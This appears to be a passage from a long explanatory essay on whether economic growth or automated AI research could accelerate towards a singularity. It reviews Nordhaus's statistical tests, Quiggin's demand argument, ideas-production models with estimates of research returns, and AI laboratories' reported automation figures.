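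Garfinkel fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population before 1700 and found an elasticity somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on rejecting an elasticity of 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but because the range includes both zero and 0.5, we can't tell from it whether there was any acceleration to extrapolate.

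Christiano still prefers the smooth curve. It has fewer adjustable numbers than a series of three exponentials, so a good fit is less likely to be an accident. Growth also clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. *A note on historical economic growth* also describes accelerating growth as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit. Roodman adds that Hanson's formula lacks a theory of how one era produces the next. Taken literally, the formula implies that industry was already growing two million years ago.

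Garfinkel gives more weight to what historians say about how economies worked. Hunters could not accumulate much capital because they moved around. Farmers depended on muscle, wood and wind. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that growing trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country with cheap coal. Such a chain of events could produce a burst of growth without any earlier trend. But historians have many competing stories like this, and Christiano points out that a long list of causes does not explain a sudden change unless something made them all happen together.

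Roodman's own tests count against a purely smooth curve. He fitted his model to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell in the model's range of predictions. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. He accepts that growth may come in episodes, and even that all the episodes may be in the past.

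The choice between a smooth curve, a series of steps and a single take-off matters for forecasting, though less than it might seem. Extending the smooth curve gives a date in this century. If growth comes in steps, Garfinkel puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent, but the pattern gives little indication of when. A single take-off gives no trend to extend. *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong 2017) takes up the statistician Cosma Shalizi's suggestion that the singularity has already happened. DeLong thinks the industrial revolution opened up the possibilities, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the world's growth is likely to follow.

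### The slowdown since the 1960s

The most recent data are also the most reliable, and they fit the hyperbola worst. A reader commenting in *Hyperbolic growth* points out that world product has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6 to about 3.5 per cent. With Roodman's elasticity of 0.55, three doublings should have raised growth from 6 to about 19 per cent. The reader takes this as weak evidence that the growth rate has already peaked. The comparison starts from a year of unusually fast growth, but starting from the 1960s average would still show a decline.

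Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the present one might be a pause of about a century. This is possible, but a model that allows for century-long pauses cannot predict a date to within 16 years.

Kremer's loop offers a more specific explanation, since growth stopped accelerating at about the time that higher output stopped leading to more people. If this explanation is right, the slowdown isn't evidence against an acceleration driven by machine researchers, because no economy has yet had many of them. But the explanation also undermines 2047 as a forecast, because Roodman's curve reaches infinity in that year by starting from the 2019 level of output and assuming that the old feedback still works. If machines restore the feedback, the date will depend on when they can do research and how fast they multiply, neither of which can be estimated from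 the Roman Empire's population figures.

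## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked what else would have to change in an economy approaching a singularity, and looked for those changes in American statistics, whereas Hanson and Roodman extrapolated from past growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) defines the singularity as a boundary that rapid progress in computing and AI would cross, after which economic growth would accelerate sharply. As a numerical threshold, Nordhaus used growth of 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in less than four years. The final version (Nordhaus 2021) appeared in a journal under the same title.

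Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. He argues that this need not affect the growth of the whole economy, because people still need goods such as food, and firms still need labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace other goods in consumption or other inputs in production.

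### Spending that shifts towards information

Suppose people buy only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information keeps getting cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, people increase their purchases of information by a larger percentage than its price falls. Information then takes a growing share of spending, and growth in total consumption rises towards 10 per cent a year. Nordhaus calls this "cost euphoria". If the elasticity is below 1, handicrafts take a growing share of spending and growth falls towards zero, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

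The ratio of the two spending shares changes each year by

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

where σ is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the productivity growth rates of information and handicrafts. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio rises by 2.5 per cent a year. Computers had about 2 per cent of American spending in 2000, and the formula would take them to 2.6 per cent after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. That is slow. Over the decade, the computers' contribution to growth would rise from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points, and they would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

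Growth by this route is also limited, because total consumption cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing part. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) therefore reserved the word "singularity" for unbounded growth, which only the production side can cause. A shift in spending could still meet the 20 per cent definition if the leading sector improved by more than 20 per cent a year, as computing has for decades.

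### Capital that takes the place of labour

In Nordhaus's supply-side model, firms produce a single good with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. People can consume the good or invest it in more capital. Labour stays constant, and capital improves by 10 per cent a year.

The table uses the standard formula for combining the two inputs, in an economy where capital starts with a third of income. Effective capital includes both the quantity and the quality of capital. Each cell gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with capital's share of income in brackets.

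| Effective capital, as a multiple of the start | Elasticity of 0.8 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) |
| 100 | 2.8 (14%) | 4.6 (33%) | 7.7 (56%) |
| 10,000 | 4.2 (5%) | 22 (33%) | 163 (76%) |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 (2%) | 100 (33%) | About 7,500 (89%) |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.8, labour limits output to about five times its starting level, however much capital is added. If the elasticity is 1.25, capital can replace labour well enough for output to keep rising, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

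Capital's share matters for growth because, in a competitive economy, it also measures how much further capital adds to output. At a share of a third, 1 per cent more effective capital raises output by 0.33 per cent. At a share of 89 per cent, it raises output by 0.89 per cent. With constant labour,

growth of output = capital's share × (improvement in capital + growth in its quantity)

If capital's share is a third, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and its quantity grows as fast as output, then output grows by 5 per cent a year. If the share is 80 per cent and the quantity of capital grows by 15 per cent a year, with the same rate of improvement, output grows by 20 per cent. Faster growth of output allows faster growth of capital, which in turn raises the growth of output. Once labour hardly matters, the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces doubles about every seven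 years, and so does the growth rate of the capital stock.

In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share passes about 80 per cent, and the growth rate goes off the top of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also grow very fast, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is finite at every date, so this economic singularity is not a mathematical one. It also doesn't require machines that do research. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

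Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, considered a similar model in 1965. He believed computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but did not expect productivity to accelerate greatly. Nordhaus thinks these beliefs conflict. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, which rules out runaway growth.

Nordhaus does not base his own doubts on physical limits. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. In theory, he says, producers could cut their use of scarce materials as fast as they expand production.

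### What the American figures showed

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side. An economy approaching a singularity should pass all of them.

| What should happen | American data | Result | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that get cheaper take a rising share of spending | 89 categories of consumption, 1929–2012 | Failed | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Private business, 1949–2014 | Failed; a slight decline around an average of 1.3 per cent a year | – |
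| Capital's share of income rises | Whole economy and non-farm business, 1948–2013 | Passed; up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Failed; a fall of 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and 0.5 per cent afterwards | – |
| Capital grows faster than output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Failed; capital fell slowly relative to output | – |
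| Information capital takes a rising share of the capital stock | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Passed; intellectual property rose from 2.8 to 6.4 per cent | More than 100 years |
| Wage growth rises | Whole economy, 1960–2013 | Failed; 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s and 1.1 per cent afterwards | – |

For the demand test, Nordhaus compared each category's change in price with its change in spending. Over the whole period, a good whose relative price rose by 1 per cent tended to gain about 0.4 per cent in relative spending, so goods that became cheaper tended to lose share. Between 1990 and 2013, goods that became cheaper tended to gain share, as the cost-euphoria story requires, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among information goods, internet services took a rapidly rising share of spending as their price fell, while photographic and video equipment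 became cheaper and lost share. In a group of well-measured industries, changing shares slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and by much less when petrol was excluded.

The rising capital share is the most interesting of the tests that were passed, but Nordhaus warns that economists do not understand why it rose. Housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise. His other results also make computers an unlikely cause. If better machines were replacing labour, the prices of capital goods should have fallen faster after 2000, when the capital share rose fastest, but they fell more slowly than before.

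The second passed test is even weaker evidence of a coming singularity. Software and research grew as a share of the capital stock, but information-processing equipment shrank from 4.5 per cent in 1990 to 3.7 per cent in 2012. To date the singularity, Nordhaus extended the trend until information capital reached 80 per cent of the stock. He took that threshold from his simulation, where it applies to capital's share of income, not to information capital's share of the stock. Almost any threshold would put the date far off. If the combined share of equipment and intellectual property kept growing at its average rate since 1960, it would take about 140 years from 2012 to reach 80 per cent, and almost a century to reach 45 per cent.

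Nordhaus also looked at the armed forces, which he considered the sector furthest ahead in replacing other inputs with information technology. Pay had risen slightly as a share of American defence spending over two decades, whereas a singularity would make that share fall.

One objection is that the statistics miss the gains. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said that economists had no good way to measure what was happening in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, and that whatever it does for them appears in the output of industries such as airlines and shops. Consumers' purchases of it came to about 2.5 per cent of national output. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, he wrote, growth for the whole economy would be off by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25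 points (2.5 per cent of 10). An error of that size would matter beside productivity growth of 1.3 per cent, but it could not hide a climb towards 20 per cent. The two tests that passed also largely avoid this problem, because they compare sums of money and don't require an estimate of how much products have improved.

### The same indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated part of this exercise. It follows 12 indicators, including three of the six that Nordhaus used in the published paper: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. On 1 July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

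| Rating in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much of an industry's supply chain consists of capital |

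The two indicators with the strongest rating correspond to the two tests that passed in 2015. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, and calculates the range of values to expect if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value in the top 5 per cent of that range counts as strong evidence. An indicator can therefore receive the highest rating by continuing to rise at its old pace, and the lab describes both as upward trends "without signs of abatement". Slow trends of this kind put the singularity about a century away in Nordhaus's calculation, and it does not move closer if they merely continue at the same pace.

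Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment is a better sign of change. It has recently recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s, which fits a boom in data-centre construction, but productivity growth has not departed from its recent levels.

The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise at first, as firms accumulate a great deal of capital before automation raises output much, but it would fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more. This makes one of Nordhaus's five failed tests weaker evidence, although he measured quality-adjusted capital, which should rise relative to output in his model.

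### Quiggin on the demand for computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar condition ten years before Nordhaus, while reading Kurzweil's book. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), he accepted that computing might become a thousand times cheaper in 20 years and asked what people would do with it. If they did mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, computing would gradually stop contributing to growth. But if digital methods took over one activity after another, each would then improve at the pace of computing. This had already happened in communications, where he estimated technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and 70 per cent a year from about 1990.

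Computing can take over the economy only if its elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people increase their use when the price falls by 1 per cent, is above 1. If the price halves ten times, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper. Total spending on it then quadruples at an elasticity of 1.2 but falls to a quarter of its original level at 0.8. Computing's share of the economy stays constant only at an elasticity of exactly 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was a little above 1.

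An elasticity of exactly 1 is suspicious, because there is usually no reason for a number to fall exactly on a borderline. Quiggin suggested a reason: in problems such as weather forecasting, steady improvements require exponential increases in computation. He admitted that he had not worked the argument through, but a simple version of it holds. If every doubling of computation adds the same amount of value, then someone who doubles their use finds an extra unit worth half as much as before. So when the price halves, they buy twice as much and spend the same total, which is an elasticity of 1.

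John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out very fast growth. He thought even a small probability of it was worth planning for, because a few years of 70 per cent growth would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in *The singularity and the knife-edge* in late November 2026, with a new introduction about AI. Firms sell the use of language models by the token, a small unit of text, and the price of a token has fallen enormously. Demand is growing fast, but Quiggin asks whether it will grow fast enough to repay the companies building the largest data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others unchanged, and investors will lose most of their money.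 He currently finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but says nobody can be sure.

The argument is most useful for a product that stays the same while its price falls. But AI systems gain new abilities, and a firm may spend more on computing because tokens can now do work they couldn't do before. Spending could then rise even if the elasticity for any given kind of work were below 1. Conversely, high demand today does not show that demand will stay high once computing has spread to the easiest uses.

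### Whether the tests would give any warning

Critics of these tests object that an elasticity estimated from past data describes how well past machines could replace people. A spreadsheet can do a clerk's arithmetic, but an economy full of spreadsheets still needs clerks for the rest of the job. A machine that could do the whole job would have a different elasticity, which nobody could estimate from data from the spreadsheet era. Davidson notes that a wide range of standard growth models, including ones designed to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. He also thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

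*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives the objection a mathematical form. In its model, an economy consists of many tasks, each of which either capital or labour can do. Production generates data, which makes capital better at the tasks it already does and lets it take over others. The set of tasks left to labour keeps shrinking, and if firms also keep accumulating capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen even if the tasks are strong complements, so that capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other at any given moment. A statistician could therefore estimate an elasticity of substitution below 1 every year and wrongly conclude that Nordhaus's singularity was impossible.

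The result depends on strong assumptions, including that data never goes out of date and eventually enables capital to do every task. It shows that a low elasticity today is compatible with an explosion later, not that an explosion is coming. The low elasticity in Nordhaus's data therefore doesn't by itself rule one out.

Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, disagreed about how much weight to give Nordhaus's tests. One commenter thought they were real evidence against a singularity soon, and on economic grounds alone would put the chance of one before 2100 below 50 per cent. But the commenter also complained that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

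Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative and recommends repeating the tests. He writes that a singularity would require AI to cover all human activities, including examining patients, reading bedtime stories and changing flat tyres. He is confident that the signals would come early enough for people to prepare. They do in his simulation, because capital improves at a steady 10 per cent a year and replaces labour gradually over decades. If most jobs are about equally hard to automate, as Hanson suggests, capital's share might barely move until just before growth jumped, and annual statistics would give little warning.

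The failed tests are therefore good evidence that no singularity was under way in the American economy when Nordhaus made them, but weaker evidence about the effects of machines that did not yet exist. Interest rates might be an earlier sign, because they depend on what people expect. By the logic of Hanson's savings model, widespread belief in explosive growth should raise real interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found the ten-year rate elevated in July 2026, but not decisively outside its historical range. Lenders may be wrong about the future, and rates can also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

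## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

In Nordhaus's model, economic growth can keep accelerating even if machines never do research. Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, which leads to an intelligence explosion only if their research effort grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists have expressed this relationship as an equation whose terms they can try to estimate.

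Most of this work concerns software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and methods used to train and run AI systems. Better chips would speed up research too, but they take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. The question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it could. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress within months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research.

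### The ideas-production function

An ideas-production function gives the pace of progress in terms of research effort and of how much researchers have already found. Chan and colleagues use the form

A′ = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of software, A′ is its growth per unit of time, and E is research effort, which counts both human and machine researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, the speed less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software quality doubles while research effort stays the same, the growth rate of quality falls by a factor of 2^β, so at β = 1 it halves.

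A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress. Now suppose that machines do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. This is Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 1 + λ − β, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

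Researchers can try to measure the ratio r before anyone has automated any AI research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.4, then under full automation one doubling of effort produces 1.4 doublings of quality. These supply 1.4 further doublings of effort, which is more than the one doubling needed for the next round.

### An example in months

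Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which are averages of central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three areas of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last.

Better software alone has recently halved the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6, and the infinite series adds up to about 19 months. The table compares this case with two lower values of r. In the last column, β is still 1.01, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

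| Software quality, as a multiple of the start | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 7.9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 12.6 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 256 | 16.8 months | 36 months | 7 years |
| 1,024 | 17.7 months | 45 months | 11.5 years |
| Infinity | 19 months | Never | Never |

Chan and colleagues read the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They use the equation for a shorter period, in which progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Reaching that speed requires software to improve about 360-fold while r stays the same. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

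The speed of the explosion depends on more than r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 0.87 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take 36 months instead of 19. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice the progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to an explosion.

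The formula gives absurd results for a very large workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That is enough for 20 million machine researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. With a λ of 1.40, going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress more than 100,000 times faster overnight. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Their example avoids the problem by starting from today's pace.

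They say there is a coherent route to an explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, and that this is reason enough for governments to prepare. They don't put a probability on it, and they say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold. They are more confident about automation, expecting AI systems to take over most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.

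### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to several kinds of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report that assumes full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for r as 1 to 4. If that range is right, fully automated research would almost certainly speed itself up, as long as nothing else held it back.

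Other estimates are less favourable. Tadepalli compares Eth and Davidson's range with later work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
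| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

More of the central values lie above 1 than below it, but four of the six ranges extend well below 1, so the evidence only slightly favours acceleration.

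The estimates also share weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, so their estimate of r will be wrong if they leave out contributors from neighbouring fields whose numbers grew at a different rate. Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have required more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, for example. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

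A further problem is that most of the figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of machine researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He combines this with three estimates based on training and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew by 0.86 on the same scale, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, far more than the margin by which his result exceeds 1.

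### Why the loop can be weak today and strong later

Full automation is still hypothetical, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at the feedback that already exists. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop gives a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, if

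return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity. For the first, which plays the same role as r, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With the first elasticity at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

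Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

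Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times in a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent a point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the engineers do, because they still have to wait for experiments to run.

However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the figure is probably rising. If the value of a point had climbed steadily from zero to produce the fourfold gain, the latest point would be worth about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold, it would be worth about 9 per cent. So the loop seems to have been too weak to sustain itself over the period as a whole, but it's harder to be sure about the newest systems. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does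 not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their result is compatible with an r above 1, because the two calculations describe different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues assume that machines do all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At 9 per cent a point, a doubling currently adds slightly less than half to research effort. With an r of 1.39, it would need to add 65 per cent for the loop to sustain itself, so the loop is still too weak. With the higher r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, 44 per cent would be enough, and the loop would be just above the threshold if the survey could be taken at face value. These comparisons are rough because the studies measure research effort differently, but they show how a weak loop could become self-sustaining as machines take over more of the work.

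### The tasks left to people

A simple ideas-production function treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do only some of them. He finds that two conditions have to hold for an explosion:

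- *Efficiency*: AI systems must become cheaper to run fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.
- *Capability*: the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough that these tasks do not become a bottleneck.

Lower costs and the ability to do new tasks can't substitute for each other. If AI systems only become cheaper, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace, as the handicrafts do in Nordhaus's example. If AI systems only learn new tasks, developers have to spread the same number of machine researchers over more work. But an explosion doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, software quality can become infinite at a finite date even though the human share approaches zero without reaching it.

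For the efficiency condition, he uses the 1.07 in the table above. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, and any return above 1 is enough.

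Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

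Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the acceleration could stall, similar to Thorstad's point about processes that engineers can speed up only in part. If AI could improve only some of the algorithms needed to train a model, the resulting spurt of growth would end unless AI began to improve the others too. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with inventing new designs. AI systems might therefore get much better at optimising algorithms without getting better at most other work.

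### Chips, data and delays

Researchers usually have to test their ideas by training models, so automated researchers might run short of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

A software-driven explosion depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, such an explosion is impossible, judging by the limited data that Chan and colleagues found. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. If small experiments are enough, the same chips can run far more of them. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but a small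 test may fail to show what works at the largest scale. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms might also need more chips before they are useful. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, an improvement brings no benefit until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. AI systems would then stop improving until the next data centre was ready, even if automated researchers produced far better algorithms. Companies can buy more chips as AI earns them more money, but that feedback loop is slower than one that depends on software alone.

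The shortage of data is probably more serious in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Much AI research can work this way too, since a system can change a program and see whether the change helps. In biology, a system would often have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

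Training runs can take three months or more, and an improvement adds to research effort only once a company has put it to use. In mathematical models, such delays can prevent progress from becoming infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches this result by setting a minimum time for each round of improvement. Li and colleagues prove it for the ideas-production function when research effort lags behind software by a fixed delay, however short the delay and however high r.

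With the delay, growth no longer becomes infinite at a particular date, but it still accelerates. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had doubled 20 times by a certain date, it would have doubled about 40 times a little over six months later. In practice, this would hardly differ from a true infinity, since both would soon run into physical limits.

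*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes a more likely, default outcome, in which growth is faster than exponential for a time but never becomes infinite. Growth speeds up as machines shorten each round of research, then settles into a very fast exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Later it levels off as the systems approach a ceiling, which might be set by the available chips, the type of algorithm or the training data.

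Companies could also choose to slow down. Li and colleagues calculate what share of its machine researchers a developer would have to move to other work, such as safety research, to turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth. With r at 1.39, the share is 47 per cent when software is ten times better than today's and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times better. Moving a constant share would only postpone the explosion. A company that slowed down in this way would fall behind rivals that did not.

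### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they have automated. Chan, Cunningham, Li and their colleagues cite several such reports by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI systems wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 |
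| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that goes to running its internal coding systems | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
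| OpenAI | Working days of AI agents per human working day | 3.1 by mid-August 2026 |

All five measure activity or automation, not the pace of progress. More lines of code do not necessarily mean better models, and a day's work by an AI agent may be worth much less than a researcher's. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figures don't provide an estimate of r or of effective research labour. OpenAI notes that it had more computing power over the same period, and that people still steer the work and cause bottlenecks.

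The 26 per cent figure is the most informative, because it covers more than code. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks AI has yet to automate.

The totals still provide a rough check on Tadepalli's assumption about capability. Between March and August, the share of work that AI did not lead fell from 99 to 74 per cent, a drop of about a quarter. His method implies that the share of tasks only people can do should have fallen by about two-thirds. If it fell by only a quarter, the return on capability would be about 1 instead of 3.45, and the tasks left to people would be as likely a bottleneck as efficiency. The comparison is loose because a company may be slow to hand over tasks that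 its systems can already do, and five months is a short period.

Anthropic compared AI systems with its own researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If much of the remaining work is of this kind, AI that chooses research directions well will not speed up research very much.

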